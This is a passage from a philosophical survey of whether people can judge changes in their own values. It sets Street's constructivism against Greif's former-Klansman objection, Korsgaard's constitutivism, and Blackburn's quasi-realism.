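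This reply is a reconstruction, and Street does not offer it in answer to Greif. Greif concludes that, because Alex had no reason to leave, nobody in such a case can legitimately criticise, blame or praise a past self. If the reply works, that conclusion does not follow, because the premise shows only that Alex can't criticise his past self for ignoring a reason.

That is still a serious loss. Remorse usually includes the thought "I should have known better", and this thought would be false. Blame also becomes harder to justify if blaming people means holding that they had good reason to act otherwise.

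The reply also brings back part of the problem with letting the speaker's values decide. Whether Alex had reason to leave still depends on the values he held when he was young, but whether his deeds were terrible depends on the values of whoever is judging. At 25, Alex could have called a man who deserts the Klan a contemptible traitor, and he would have been correct in the same sense. So a constructivist can correctly say, by present standards, that a person's former values were worse, but the former self could have said the same about the present values.

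### Deciding whom to become

Greif thinks the same argument applies to the future. If Alex's values are going to change radically and he isn't making any factual mistakes, he can't correctly judge the person he will become, or even whether he wants to become that person. Greif concludes that people can't legitimately set long-term goals for who they want to be, and that Street's view leaves them "locked" into the period around the present.

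This conclusion is harder to defend than the one about regret. When Alex decides whether to become a certain sort of person, his present values are the ones that count, because he is deciding what to do now. If his later self would be bad by those values, he has a reason to prevent the change, even if that later self will be glad to have changed. Street's view therefore allows Alex to have long-term goals, but not to say that his later self will be making a mistake by abandoning them.

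The trouble is that a person's present and future selves can then have reasons to work against each other. Parfit imagined a man who cares about his pain in the usual way, except that he doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays. *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) discusses a version in which the man's preferences change when Tuesday arrives, so that he regrets scheduling an agonising operation for that day. Street comments that the different stages of the man in this version are at war.

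Alex's younger and older selves could also work against each other. If the young Alex foresaw that he would turn against racism, he might have had good reason to get a Klan tattoo on his neck, so that the people he later came to respect would not accept him. The older Alex would have equally good reason to get it removed.

Shemmer's partial remedy is that people can have reasons to keep their attitudes towards the future fairly stable. People often misjudge what they really care about, and a policy of giving some weight to their future reasons can protect them from acting on such mistakes. The careless hiker may be wrong to think he doesn't mind ending up in a wheelchair, so he may have reason to treat his future suffering as important. Shemmer thinks the strength of such reasons varies from person to person. They seem weakest for someone like the young Alex, who knew what he cared about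 and hated the man he was going to become.

### Accepting that Alex is mistaken

Constructivists could also accept that if the young Alex had no reason to leave, the older Alex is mistaken to think he did. Street already accepts something similar about other people. According to Guardo, she thinks it entirely possible for an ideally coherent Caligula to have conclusive reasons to torture others for fun. It is hard to see why the same reasoning should not apply to a person's own former self.

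Mitchell defends this attitude towards changes in people's reasons. In Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*, Nora Helmer leaves her husband and three young children after a drastic change in her values. Mitchell assumes for the sake of argument that she no longer has a reason to promote her children's well-being. If she changed back a week later, she would have the reason again. Mitchell admits that this conflicts with the intuition that moral reasons are permanent, but argues that the conflict is tolerable because deep values rarely change so suddenly, so people's reasons are usually stable.

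Jaeger thinks the problem may be much more serious. If people's moral development consists largely in coming to see reasons they had missed, a theory that discounts those reasons is implausible. Mitchell's point about stability doesn't really resolve this. People may take decades to grow out of their values, and when they look back, how much their standpoint has changed matters more than how quickly it changed.

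How serious this option's drawbacks are therefore depends on how many people are like Greif's Alex. If most former racists had at least some values that counted decisively against racism, they can keep their remorse in full. The others can still regret what they did, but only if they give up the thought that they had reason to do otherwise.

### Breaking with values or changing them

Constructivists who say that the young Alex ignored some of his own values assume that people can have values they don't live by. This assumption is open to Greif's doubt about the smoker who says "To hell with it!" despite his plans for his seventies. The smoker may be violating his values, or he may have changed them. Similarly, if the young Alex felt a moment of pity for someone he was beating and then suppressed it, he may have violated a value or may never have had it.

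Mitchell distinguishes valuing something from desiring it. A man on a diet may want chocolate torte without thinking that it would be good to eat it, and a driver may have a sudden urge to pull faces at pedestrians. Neither desire affects what the person has reason to do. Street's rule about means and ends doesn't apply to mere desires, since you can want a holiday in the Caribbean without wanting to work overtime to pay for it. So the smoker may have given in to a craving while his values stayed the same. Similarly, the young Alex's moment of pity would not be enough to show that he valued kindness.

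Greif assumes that people are normally the authority on what they value, so the smoker's outburst counts as good evidence of a change. Shemmer gives a reason to doubt this, since people often misjudge what they care about and others may sometimes know better. Even if nobody can tell what the smoker values, there may still be a fact about it. Street's distinction may therefore exist even though, as Greif has shown, it is hard to apply.

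Sankaran (2014), in *Two Essays on Constructivism*, raises another worry about standards that people set for themselves, asking what determines which further commitments follow from a person's judgements. If only the person's own opinion determines this, whatever the person does will seem correct, and there will be no standard they could fail to meet. Sankaran cites the philosopher Robert Brandom, who asked how people can bind themselves if whatever they accept as correct is correct.

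A similar point could apply to the smoker. If he can cancel his plans just by dismissing them, it is hard to see how they ever constrained him. But people usually can't stop caring about something by announcing that they have. The smoker may still be anxious about his lungs next month, in which case his plans are still a standard for him.

Greif also assumes that the smoker can't have both changed his values and made a normative mistake. But he could have made a mistake by changing them. At the moment he gave up his plans, he still had them, and he knew that they counted decisively against what he was doing. By the standard that applied to him then, he shouldn't have given them up. Once he has given them up, he no longer has the reasons to stop smoking that depended on them.

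### Reasons that come from mistakes

Greif's last objection relies on changes of this kind. If people revise their values because they are wrong about what follows from them, they acquire a new standpoint, and their reasons now depend on that. Greif imagines someone who starts with five judgements and makes mistakes in two successive revisions:

| Stage | Judgements the person holds | Judgements that are correct for the person |
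|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 1, 2, 3, 6, 7 |
| After wrongly rejecting 1 | 2, 3, 4, 5 | 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 |
| After wrongly rejecting 2 and adopting 8 | 3, 4, 5, 8 | 4, 5, 8, 9 |

Greif stipulates these lists to show what could happen. The first and last sets of correct judgements do not overlap. Judgements 4 and 5 are errors at the start and correct at the end. Judgement 3 is correct at first and later becomes an error, although the person holds it throughout.

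Something like this could have happened to the young Alex. Suppose he valued kindness as a boy, and it fitted well with everything else he cared about. After his brother called him weak, he wrongly concluded that kindness was incompatible with loyalty to his family, and he gave it up. A few more such mistakes left him with nothing that counted against joining the Klan. Street would have to say that Alex then had no reason not to join, even though he would have had one if he had reasoned better. In Greif's argument, Alex can't be right to regret his racism because it was so thorough. But that thoroughness would itself be the result of mistakes by his own earlier standards.

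Greif thinks this makes it harder to take reasons seriously. There seems to be little point in trying to make correct judgements if they are correct only because of earlier mistakes. Greif adds that if reasons for belief also depend on people's standpoints, as Street thinks, bad reasoning can change what people ought to believe.

A constructivist could answer that mistakes affect people's reasons on any view. If you board the wrong train, you acquire a reason to get off at the next station, but it was still the wrong train. Your destination, however, stays the same, and it explains both why boarding was a mistake and why you should get off. In Greif's example, the mistake changes the person's values, which correspond to the destination, and nothing in their final standpoint gives them a reason to return to their former values.

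Humean constructivists already accept that people's starting values depend on luck, including where they were born and how their ancestors evolved, so they may wonder why it is worse for values to depend on mistakes. One difference is that a child who picks up values by luck hasn't failed by any standard of its own, whereas the boy who gave up kindness had a reason to keep it. Street can say that he made a mistake when he gave it up, but not that the man he became had a reason to recover it, unless something else he still valued gave him one.

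A constructivist could try to avoid this by judging people by the values they had before they made any mistakes. But people reason badly from an early age, so this would probably mean using the values of a small child, which few adults would accept as the standard for judging their own.

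## Do all agents share a standard simply by being agents, or by living with others?

Alex's case is hard for Street because, on her view, the young Alex's reasons came from the particular values he held. Kantian constructivists think some reasons come simply from being an agent, meaning someone who acts for reasons. If they are right, Alex had a reason to leave the Klan even if all his particular values supported staying, and he can now truthfully say that he overlooked that reason.

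### Korsgaard's argument from identity to humanity

Korsgaard gives the best-known argument for such a reason in *The Sources of Normativity* (1996). She begins with people's ability to step back from their impulses. Someone who wants revenge can ask whether wanting it is any reason to take it. Korsgaard thinks that to answer, people need some idea of who they are and what makes their lives worth living, which she calls a practical identity. Being a mother, a soldier or somebody's friend can be a practical identity, and each gives a person reasons to do some things and avoid others.

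Her argument then goes roughly as follows:

1. People who reflect can't act without taking something to be a reason.
2. They find their reasons in their practical identities.
3. They could give up any particular identity. A soldier can resign, and friends can part.
4. They can't do without practical identities altogether, because they are reflective beings who need reasons in order to act. Korsgaard calls this feature of people their humanity.
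5. So anyone who takes an identity seriously is relying on the importance of being human in this sense, and must value their own humanity.

This kind of argument is called transcendental because it starts from something people can't help doing and works back to what they must accept in order to do it. Step 5 covers only a person's own humanity. To extend it to other people, Korsgaard argues that reasons are public, much as the meanings of words are, so if my humanity gives me reasons, yours gives me reasons too.

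Suppose that both arguments succeed. Owen, a gentle nurse, comes to enjoy frightening his patients and to think of himself as a man above pity. His new identity depends on his humanity just as his old one did, so he is still committed to valuing humanity, including that of his patients. He may approve of the change, but it is as bad from his new standpoint as from his old one. Street could say that it is bad from his new standpoint only if he still had other values that counted against cruelty.

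The argument helps less with Nora's case, since people who value humanity can still disagree about loyalty and honesty. Walden (2018), in *Practical Reason Not as Such*, doubts that such a general principle settles even simpler cases. For example, it is unclear whether the principle always requires you to leave a note after denting someone's car, or to break one man's arm to save fifty people's lives.

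### Can agency alone supply a value?

Korsgaard claims that agents must value their humanity, and Street asks what "must" means here. If it means that agents have a reason to value their humanity whatever else they value, Korsgaard has assumed a stance-independent truth, which constructivists are trying to do without. If the claim is instead true by definition, like the claim that parents have children, it gives nobody a reason to do anything. A childless man isn't breaking a rule of parenthood, and a being that took nothing to be a reason wouldn't be failing in its duties as an agent, because it wouldn't be an agent.

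In a passage Bagnoli quotes, Street complains that Korsgaard loses sight of the central constructivist point that there are no facts about reasons apart from the standpoint of someone who already takes things to be reasons. Korsgaard imagines people standing back from all their identities and asking why they should accept any of them. Street thinks people who did this would have set aside everything they could use to answer.

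Kantians can reply using only the rule about means and ends, which Street accepts. Whatever people are trying to do, they need to be alive to do it, and they probably need some freedom too. If they have reason to take the necessary means to their ends, every agent has reason to want life and freedom. Alan Gewirth developed a moral theory from this idea in *Reason and Morality* (1978).

The reply identifies a reason that all agents share, but not a very useful one. Street's imaginary organism that values only its own death has to stay alive until it reaches the poisonous plant, and has no reason to live after that. My need for freedom also gives me a reason to want my own freedom, but not yours. Gewirth argued that I must claim freedom simply because I am an agent, and must therefore grant the same claim to every other agent. But a torturer may want freedom only because it is useful to him,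 and his freedom is even more useful to him if his victims have none.

### Caligula and the man who ignored Tuesdays

In a 1999 discussion of Korsgaard's lectures, Allan Gibbard imagined a torturer who thinks he has reason to torture people for fun and who makes no mistake of fact or logic. Philosophers now call him the ideally coherent Caligula. If he is possible, then valuing other people's humanity doesn't follow from being an agent, so Korsgaard is wrong. But Caligula is also awkward for Street, who has to say that he does have reason to torture people for fun.

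Parfit imagined a man who is indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache next Wednesday, although he knows that the agony will hurt as much on Tuesday as on any other day. Parfit thought this plainly irrational, because the day of the week is no reason to care less about pain. Street argued in a 2009 essay on people with strange but coherent values that whether it is a reason depends on the man's own values.

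Her main defence is that people don't imagine the eccentrics carefully enough. She writes, in a line Hopster quotes, that an accurately imagined one would look "more like an interesting visitor from another planet than a human being". In the Tuesday case, if the man is still indifferent when Tuesday arrives, he won't mind the pain while he feels it, so his choice is like scheduling an operation for a day when he will be under anaesthetic.

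Hopster describes a Caligula who knows exactly how much torture hurts, expects others to hate and punish him for it, can think of plenty of other ways to have fun, and still thinks he has most reason to torture. The historical emperor probably wasn't like this. He had a reputation for killing on a whim, and nothing suggests he was reflective or well informed, so he may well have been mistaken by his own standards.

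The philosopher Michael Bratman objects that our ordinary thinking about reasons supports Gibbard, who denies that Caligula would have a reason to torture people even if his values were coherent. Hopster replies with experiments on ordinary thinking, in which participants are asked whether at least one side of a disagreement must be mistaken. Sarkissian and colleagues (2011) found that people usually say yes when both sides belong to their own culture, but less often when one side comes from a very different culture or from outer space. The answers also vary by topic. In a 2013 study by Wright and colleagues, most participants classed first-trimester abortion as a moral issue, but only 15% of answers treated it as an objective one, compared with 60% to 85% for robbing a bank to pay for a holiday.

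Hopster acknowledges that no experimenter had asked about Caligula, and surveys can only measure what people believe about moral mistakes. A realist could also accept that coherent torturers are extremely rare and still say that any who existed would be mistaken. Street's defence also helps less with the young Alex. The Klan had millions of members in the 1920s, many of them respectable neighbours, so we can picture one without imagining an alien. Perhaps they were all less coherent than Caligula, but Street would have to find the conflict in each man's values before she could say that he had reason to leave.

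### Why be an agent?

Constitutivism is the family of views that derive norms from what is constitutive of agency. Besides Korsgaard, its best-known defender is David Velleman, who thinks that people count as acting only if they are partly trying to make sense of themselves. Enoch (2011), in *New Waves in Metaethics*, objects that someone might not care whether he counts as an agent. Enoch imagines a "shmagent", a being that lacks whatever is constitutive of agency but otherwise resembles an agent as closely as possible. Even if Korsgaard could show that agents must value humanity, and so that Caligula doesn't fully count as one, Caligula could answer that he is content to be a shmagent.

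Constitutivists often compare agency to a game. A chess player who asks why she should try to checkmate her opponent seems not to have understood chess. But Enoch points out that anyone making the opening moves of chess is also playing chess*, which you win only by giving checkmate in an even number of moves. You have no reason to aim for an even number, because you have no reason to play chess*. So being in a game doesn't by itself give you a reason to win it, and the same may be true of agency.

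Velleman and Luca Ferrero reply that agency is inescapable. You can quit a game of chess, but you can't choose to stop being an agent without acting, since even suicide is an action. Anyone who asks why they should care about the aim of agency is also asking for a reason, which only an agent would do. If Velleman is right about what agents aim at, the questioner already cares about making sense.

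Enoch is willing to grant this, but says that "you do care" doesn't answer "why should I care?" Enoch rejects patriotism on moral grounds, yet is moved by the national anthem and the fortunes of the national tennis team. These feelings won't go away, but that doesn't show that Enoch ought to have them. Catching the sceptic in a contradiction doesn't help either. Enoch imagines a philosopher who submits a paper to a journal arguing that philosophers shouldn't write papers. She has broken her own rule, but her arguments may still be good, and the rest of us would have to answer them.

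Constitutivists also face a trade-off. If they include more in agency, they can derive more from it, but it becomes less plausible that all agents have it. Velleman's aim of making sense to oneself doesn't obviously rule out torture, since Caligula may make perfect sense to himself. Valuing everybody's humanity would rule it out, but it is doubtful that Caligula has to do so in order to act.

If some attitude were inescapable, Owen would have it both before and after he became cruel. Enoch objects that this wouldn't show that Owen should have it. A Kantian could answer that constructivists recognise no further standard by which a value that everyone must hold could turn out to be wrong. But on Street's account, a value also has to withstand scrutiny in light of the person's other values. The cruel Owen might find that his remaining respect for humanity conflicts with everything else he cares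 about, just as Enoch finds that his patriotism conflicts with his principles. Korsgaard would have to show that Owen's other values depend on respect for humanity, so that he can't use them to reject it.

Street can't rely much on the shmagency objection herself. She says that people who ignore the means to their ends aren't really valuing anything, and a shmagent could ask what is so good about valuing.

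### Standards for kinds of thing

Judith Jarvis Thomson drew standards from many kinds of thing besides agents. In *Normativity* (2008), she argued that for some kinds, what it is to be a member determines what it is to be a good one. A toaster that always burns the toast is a bad toaster, but there is no such thing as a bad pebble. Human beings also have such a standard, so Owen may have become a worse human being whatever he now values.

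Klenk and van de Poel (2023), in *Not a Good Fix*, argue that Thomson's theory can't explain changes in what is valuable, as opposed to changes in what people care about. Their example is the Junkers G.38, an airliner that carried up to 34 passengers in luxury. Experts in the 1930s rightly called it excellent, but it would be a poor airliner now, partly because a good airliner now has to limit its environmental damage. On Thomson's theory, each kind of thing sets its own standard, so if the standard for airliners is different now, today's airliners are a new kind and nothing has changed in value.

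Thomson could say that the G.38 was good for an aircraft of the 1930s. Klenk and van de Poel reply that the standard would then depend partly on the decade, whereas on Thomson's theory only kinds like "airliner" can set a standard.

A standard that never changes may still not give us a single measure for Nora's old and new values. Thomson also thought that anyone who knows what an umbrella is knows what makes a good one. Suppose the same is true of friends. The old Nora thinks a good friend would conceal the fraud, and the new Nora thinks a good friend would report it, though both know what a friend is. By Klenk and van de Poel's reasoning, they must be thinking of different kinds of friend rather than disagreeing about one, so Nora may have become better as one kind and worse as the other.

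Klenk and van de Poel leave open whether their argument applies to other constitutivists, who could drop Thomson's claim about knowledge or let the standards vary with circumstances. They suspect that letting the standards vary would remove constitutivism's main attraction, which is that its standards don't depend on anyone's interests.

### Reasons that come from a way of life

Walden thinks the debate between Korsgaard and Street leaves out a large part of people's psychology, namely the social norms that fall between what all agents share and what each person happens to value. People have absorbed these norms so thoroughly that they hardly notice some of their options.

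Walden gives the example of Igor, who lives in a culture of honour. When a man insults him, Igor seems to have a reason to challenge the man to a duel. On Street's account, this reason follows from Igor's concern for his honour only if a duel is necessary to keep it. Strictly speaking, a duel isn't necessary, because Igor could humiliate the man with a clever trick or make a speech that persuades the whole town that honour is about respect for law. Street could fill the gap by attributing further opinions about tricks and speeches to Igor, but Igor has probably never considered them. Walden's solution is that the duel is necessary given the options Igor's upbringing leaves open to him.

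Something similar happens when Igor wants a cup of tea, finds a long queue, and is late for an appointment. He could push to the front. But if he has absorbed the norm of queuing, he has to choose between the tea and the appointment, even if he sees no value in queues and doesn't care what people think of him. Walden compares these background norms to what Thomas Kuhn called paradigms, the shared assumptions that guide scientists in choosing problems and recognising solutions.

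On Walden's account, people who share a way of life share some reasons that not every possible agent has. Walden adopts Kurt Baier's suggestion that a society's customs are moral if its members regularly criticise and revise them. People who grow up with such customs mostly don't think of stealing when they get the chance, and Walden concludes that they then have no reason to steal.

Applying this to changes in values has two odd results. First, people find such norms hard to shake off, so Igor's reasons might lag behind his values for years, as when he despises queues but still can't push in. Second, and more troubling, Walden admits that professional burglars can train themselves out of the usual inhibitions and then lose the reasons that came with them, so a man could escape the standard he fails by becoming worse.

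### Answering to other people

*Toward a Post-Kantian Constructivism* identifies two problems for Kantian constructivism. One is that nobody can derive definite norms from agency, and the other is that Korsgaard's view of agency is too individualistic to account for the social side of morality. Some Humean constructivists have tried to solve the second problem by starting from people who live together and judge one another's conduct.

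Julia Driver, who developed a view of this kind in response to Parfit, thinks that all social beings share certain reasons. As Bagnoli reports, Driver's argument draws on Hume. If people judged one another's conduct only by how it affected themselves, they could hardly discuss morality at all. They therefore correct for their own position, which lets them understand and criticise one another. Driver also suggests that it may be psychologically necessary for human beings to treat other people's well-being as some reason to act.

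This seems to apply to Owen, who presumably still complains when his colleagues mistreat him, and so relies on standards that also condemn his treatment of the patients. But Caligula could use the language of morality without accepting its standards. He might even need to understand those standards very well to predict what will horrify people.

Bagnoli, a Kantian, thinks Humeans like Driver recognise that some moral judgements are meant to have authority over everyone, but fail to show that they do. This seems a fair criticism of the appeal to psychology. If nearly all humans can't help caring about others, a constructivist can say that nearly all humans have reason to be kind. The exceptions would still have no such reason, even though they are the people we most wanted to say had one.

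### Standards that a society argues its way to

In *Context, Intersubjectivism, and Value*, Maclure (2020) accepts much of Humean constructivism but thinks Street concentrates too much on individuals. Evolution may explain why people care for their children and share burdens fairly within a group, but it doesn't explain how they arrived at principles such as the equal dignity of all human beings. Maclure thinks these principles come from a long history of people arguing, claiming rights and resisting injustice.

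For example, Canadian authorities took Indigenous children from their communities and put them in residential schools, which kept them from their families during the school year and forbade them to speak their own languages. Few Canadians now think this was acceptable. Maclure thinks Canadians changed their minds because Indigenous peoples resisted and demanded recognition, not because Canadians spontaneously saw a moral truth or worked through a philosopher's procedure. Maclure allows that realists could still say the schools violated independent moral facts, but considers the historical explanation simpler.

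On Maclure's view, the standard belongs to a society, and individuals can't cancel it. A parent who sees nothing wrong with hurting children still violates a norm, and others can rightly blame that parent. Because people in a society disagree, its shared outlook also contains principles that critics can use against its customs. A constructivist can now say that the young Alex had reason to leave the Klan by the standards of his society, even if he had none by his own, because he lived in a country officially committed to equality, where many people took that commitment seriously.

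However, Korsgaard's question about authority comes up again, because Alex can ask why he should care what his society thinks. Maclure answers that a society's norms give its members reasons, though other reasons can outweigh them. Street could say that Alex's reasons came from things he already cared about, but Maclure can't always say that.

The history is also better evidence of why attitudes changed than of whether they improved. If the resistance had failed and its supporters had died out, Canada's shared outlook might still approve of the schools. Maclure concedes that the view offers no way to criticise a morally homogeneous society, the extreme case being a nation of Caligulas.

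Maclure also quotes the philosopher Michele Moody-Adams, who thinks that slavery persisted because people wilfully ignored the suffering of others. If that is right, many slaveholders already had some concern for suffering but avoided applying it. Their descendants could then have corrected something that was a mistake even by the slaveholders' own standards. Street can explain this kind of improvement most easily.

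### Explaining how people get better

To explain moral improvement, constructivists have to say how people can recognise moral reasons they had missed, and how those reasons can come to motivate them. Street has little trouble explaining motivation, since she thinks that judging you have a reason already motivates you. But she can say that people missed a moral reason only if that reason followed from their own values.

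Korsgaard can say that everyone had such reasons all along. She has more difficulty explaining motivation, because the cruel Owen might find no fault in her argument and still feel nothing for his patients. She can say that the argument would move him if he were fully rational, but that doesn't explain how someone like Owen becomes more rational.

Bagnoli defends a third version, on which moral feeling is part of practical reason. People who reason about what to do must be able to justify themselves to others as equals, and they experience this requirement as respect. Owen would improve by becoming more responsive to his patients' claims on him, so he would come to see his reasons and be moved by them at the same time. This is probably the best of the three explanations of moral improvement, but it is also the most exposed to Enoch's trade-off. If practical reason includes respect for others,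 then Caligula may plan his tortures with great intelligence without using practical reason in this sense, and he can ask why he should use it.

### Agreement across standpoints

If one of these arguments worked, and some judgement followed from every standpoint, a constructivist would have shown that the judgement has what Hopster calls standpoint-invariance. Standpoint-invariance comes in degrees. A judgement is more objective when it follows from more varied standpoints, so agreement among a few very different people counts for more than agreement among a thousand similar ones.

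Nora's case shows how far such agreement might reach. Let *h* be the weight that someone gives to honesty, from 0 to 1, with the rest going to loyalty. Concealing the fraud scores 10(1 − *h*), and reporting it scores 10*h*. Now add a third option, which is to protect the friend by framing an innocent colleague. It scores only 4 for loyalty, since it also betrays a colleague, and −10 for honesty, which makes a total of 4 − 14*h*. Concealing beats framing by

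10(1 − *h*) − (4 − 14*h*) = 6 + 4*h*,

which is positive for every weight from 0 to 1. So everyone in this range agrees that Nora shouldn't frame the colleague, and if she had come to favour doing so, both her old and her new weights would show that she was making a mistake. But they don't agree about whether to report the fraud, which scores higher than concealing it only if *h* is more than 0.5. A shared standard can therefore condemn some changes and still be silent about the one Nora actually went through.

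The agreement also depends on which agents the range includes. A trickster who loves deceit for its own sake might give honesty a weight of −1 and loyalty a weight of 0. Framing the colleague would then score 10, and concealing the fraud 0. Hopster suggests that we shouldn't count coherent people with very bizarre values as moral agents. The judgement could then still hold for all moral agents. But this protects the agreement by excluding those who disagree, and it doesn't give the trickster a reason to behave differently. Hopster accepts that there may be no ultimate ground for deciding who is right in such a conflict, and calls this a tragic side of morality.

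Even a judgement that followed from every possible standpoint wouldn't be stance-independent, because its truth would depend on what valuing involves. Realists can say that cruelty would be the kind of thing that is bad even in a universe where nobody valued anything. If we count only the standpoints that exist in that universe, this judgement trivially follows from all of them, because there are none, but so does the judgement that cruelty is good. Counting possible standpoints as well would avoid this result, but the badness of cruelty would then depend on what those possible valuers were committed to.

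## Can we call a change a deterioration while relying only on our own values?

Most people would say cruelty would still be wrong even if everyone came to enjoy it. Realists interpret this as a claim about a truth that doesn't depend on anyone's values. Constructivists could try to derive the wrongness of cruelty from values that all agents share, but someone like Caligula may not share them. Quasi-realists think people are right to say cruelty would still be wrong, and need only their own values to say it.

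Quasi-realism starts from expressivism, the view that moral judgements express attitudes, such as disapproval, instead of representing facts. Early expressivists like A. J. Ayer concluded that moral sentences are neither true nor false. Simon Blackburn, who began the quasi-realist project in the 1980s, saw nothing wrong with ordinary talk of moral truth and error, and tried to show that expressivists could keep it.

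### Judging one situation with the attitudes of another

*Error and the Limits of Quasi-Realism* (Bex-Priestley, 2018) describes the quasi-realist view that people who call stealing wrong are expressing disapproval of it. If they add that this is true, they express the same disapproval again, because on this view calling a judgement true adds nothing to making it. "Torture is wrong regardless of what we think of it" expresses disapproval of torture in all circumstances, including those in which we like it.

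The last step depends on separating the attitudes people have in an imagined situation from the attitudes we use to judge it. Suppose Owen, a gentle nurse, imagines coming to enjoy frightening his patients. He can predict that he would then approve of himself, but he judges that future by the attitudes he has now, so he condemns both frightening the patients and enjoying it. He therefore calls the change a deterioration, and expecting to be glad of it later gives him no reason to withdraw that judgment.

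Unlike Street's view, quasi-realism lets the older Alex say that he had a conclusive reason to leave the Klan when he was young, even though nothing in his values at the time supported leaving. On this view, he is applying his present opposition to racism to his younger self. He isn't describing his present values, so the young Alex can't agree with him by saying "yes, that's how you will feel", and has to deny what the older Alex asserts. Quasi-realists also don't have to say that each of them was right at the time, because calling the young Alex's judgement true would mean endorsing it.

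Some philosophers doubt that this captures what people mean. In a commentary on Dworkin's essay, Blackburn (1996) agrees with him that "genocide would have been wrong whatever people thought about it" is itself a moral remark, to be assessed like any other. *Why Quasi-Realism cannot Accommodate Moral Mind-Independence* objects that most people take such remarks to be about the nature of morality, and that quasi-realists can't plausibly explain why so many speakers would misunderstand their own words. Blackburn allows that some people may be trying to say something more, but treats this as an empirical question. If they are, quasi-realists haven't preserved everything in ordinary moral talk, but may still have preserved enough to condemn what Owen became.

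### Ann and Ben

Street attacked quasi-realism in "Mind-Independence Without the Mystery" (2011) with an example of two people, Ann and Ben, who have different moral standards. In the version Blackburn gives in *Sharon Street on The Independent Normative Truth as such*, Ben is soft-hearted and thinks it would be wrong to kick dogs for fun even if everybody thought it was fine. Ann comes from a less sentimental culture and thinks it would be fine even if everybody thought it was wrong. Both say there are independent normative truths.

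Street argues that this agreement revives her Darwinian dilemma. If there are independent truths about value, we can ask whether evolution pushed people's judgements towards them. Quasi-realists can't dismiss the question by giving "independent truth" an expressivist meaning, because they can give the question an expressivist meaning too. They also have no more evidence than realists do that natural selection favoured insight into value. Street concludes that quasi-realists, having affirmed these truths, must regard people as "in all likelihood hopeless" at recognising them.

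Blackburn replies that Ann and Ben agree on very little. Two people can both believe that John said something true at breakfast, one because of his remark about the weather and the other because of his remark about the trains. It doesn't follow that they both believe in some further truth, which might have nothing to do with either remark. Ann and Ben each have particular moral judgements in mind, and each would still hold them when imagining people who felt differently. According to Blackburn, Street treats these separate judgements as belief in a single hidden truth that could be anything. He compares her to philosophers who argued that because our senses sometimes mislead us, the real world might be entirely unlike anything we perceive.

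Blackburn thinks we have to judge changes in values by the values we already hold. The philosopher Otto Neurath compared people revising their beliefs to sailors rebuilding a ship at sea, who stand on some planks while they replace others. To find out whether evolution helped us to recognise moral truths, Blackburn thinks we should start with the ones we are surest of. He is sure that happiness is better than misery, and supposes that evolution and culture produced this conviction, so in this case they pushed him towards a truth. He says the same about sympathy, and thinks there are many other examples. When he tries to imagine preferring misery to happiness, he imagines someone who has turned away from the good.

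Street had anticipated an answer like this. As in her reply to third-factor explanations, she contrasts moral judgement with eyesight. We can defend eyesight by explaining why detecting solid objects is useful, but valuing survival helps people survive whether or not survival is really valuable. Blackburn accepts that moral judgement has no such defence but doesn't think it needs one. If you believe that colours depend on how we respond to things, you won't worry that evolution may have made us see all of them wrongly.

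The comparison with colour gives Blackburn less support than he needs. If a population saw grass as we see tomatoes, we might well say that grass was a different colour for them and that nobody was mistaken. But Blackburn wants to say that people who enjoy cruelty are mistaken. His commentary on Dworkin also shows that he is wary of theories that liken moral properties to colours.

Allan Gibbard, another leading quasi-realist, replied to Street in the same volume. He grants that we would have no knowledge of normative truths if they had to meet the same standards of evidence as facts about solid objects, but he proposes that they don't have to. Street could fairly ask what justifies the lower standard, apart from the fact that it would solve the problem.

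Sinclair and Chamberlain (2022), in *The Evolutionary Debunking of Quasi-Realism*, think quasi-realists can do better than list the judgements they are sure of. The fact that murder ends lives may explain why it is true that murder is wrong, and similarly for other judgements, but such a list doesn't explain why careful reflection usually leads to true ones. Their explanation has three steps:

1. Whether something is right or wrong depends on certain non-moral features, such as how much pain it causes.
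2. Well-informed, impartial reflection generally makes people aware of those features.
3. People who are aware of them generally respond with appropriate attitudes.

The first step is a moral claim. Sinclair and Chamberlain think they are entitled to it because anyone who asks why our moral beliefs are generally true has already granted that they are. The explanation resembles realists' third-factor explanations. Any of its steps could turn out to be false, which Sinclair and Chamberlain count as an advantage over constructivism, since they say constructivism guarantees that its favoured method of reflection gets the right answers.

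### Progress since the days of dog-fighting

Blackburn thinks that Street's argument, if it worked, would refute far more than quasi-realism. Christians, for example, also think that people could come to admire things that don't deserve it, and they have no guarantee that evolution fitted us to listen to the right revelations. According to Blackburn, the argument would leave every moral theorist with three options:

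1. Deny that evolution, culture or any other contingent influence shaped our moral judgements.
2. Say that a world whose people enjoyed cruelty to animals would be just as good as ours, and that giving up bear-baiting and legal dog-fights was not moral progress.
3. Be a complete moral sceptic.

Street rejects the first and third, so Blackburn thinks she is left with the second. He writes, "If this is constructivism, then heaven help us."

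As it stands, this criticism is unfair to Street. Calling the two worlds equally good would rank them, and she denies that there is any ranking apart from people's values. By her own values, the world with dog-fights is worse, and she can say so. She can also say that many of the spectators were mistaken by their own values, such as a man who bet on dog-fights but sat up all night with a sick spaniel.

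But other spectators may have had consistent values that gave no weight to the pain of animals. Street has to say that these spectators had no reason to stay away. If their great-grandchildren came to care about animals, then on her view the great-grandchildren changed their values and can be glad of it, but they didn't notice a reason that the spectators had missed. Blackburn can say that they did notice one. So constructivists can talk about moral progress, but in some cases they mean less by it than most people do.

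Blackburn also argues that Street's objection applies to her own theory. Street thinks people can be wrong about their reasons if they haven't reflected enough, so she must accept that something might have been wrong even if they had thought otherwise. That seems to be the independence that Ann and Ben affirm.

However, Street needs only limited independence to allow for these mistakes. Kicking dogs can be a mistake for someone who approves of it if it conflicts with the rest of that person's values. The realism she attacks concerns truths independent of all our evaluative attitudes at once, and her theory contains no such truths. Blackburn's does, at least as he interprets them, since he says that coming to prefer misery "across the board" would still be a deterioration. Because Street claims less independence, she escapes her own objection but can't say that the consistent spectators missed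 a reason.

Blackburn and Street both argue against the view that there are irreducible normative facts outside the causal order of nature. Blackburn thinks Street has shown that if there were such facts, our moral feelings might have nothing to do with them.

### Could my own values be beyond correction?

In *Ruling Passions* (1998), Blackburn argues that people who judge everything by their own attitudes can still think those attitudes might be wrong. He admires information, sensitivity, maturity, imagination and coherence, and knows that other people form bad opinions because they lack them. He says it would be "unpardonably smug" to think he couldn't lack them too. When he says he might be mistaken, he means that he might change his mind if he improved in these ways.

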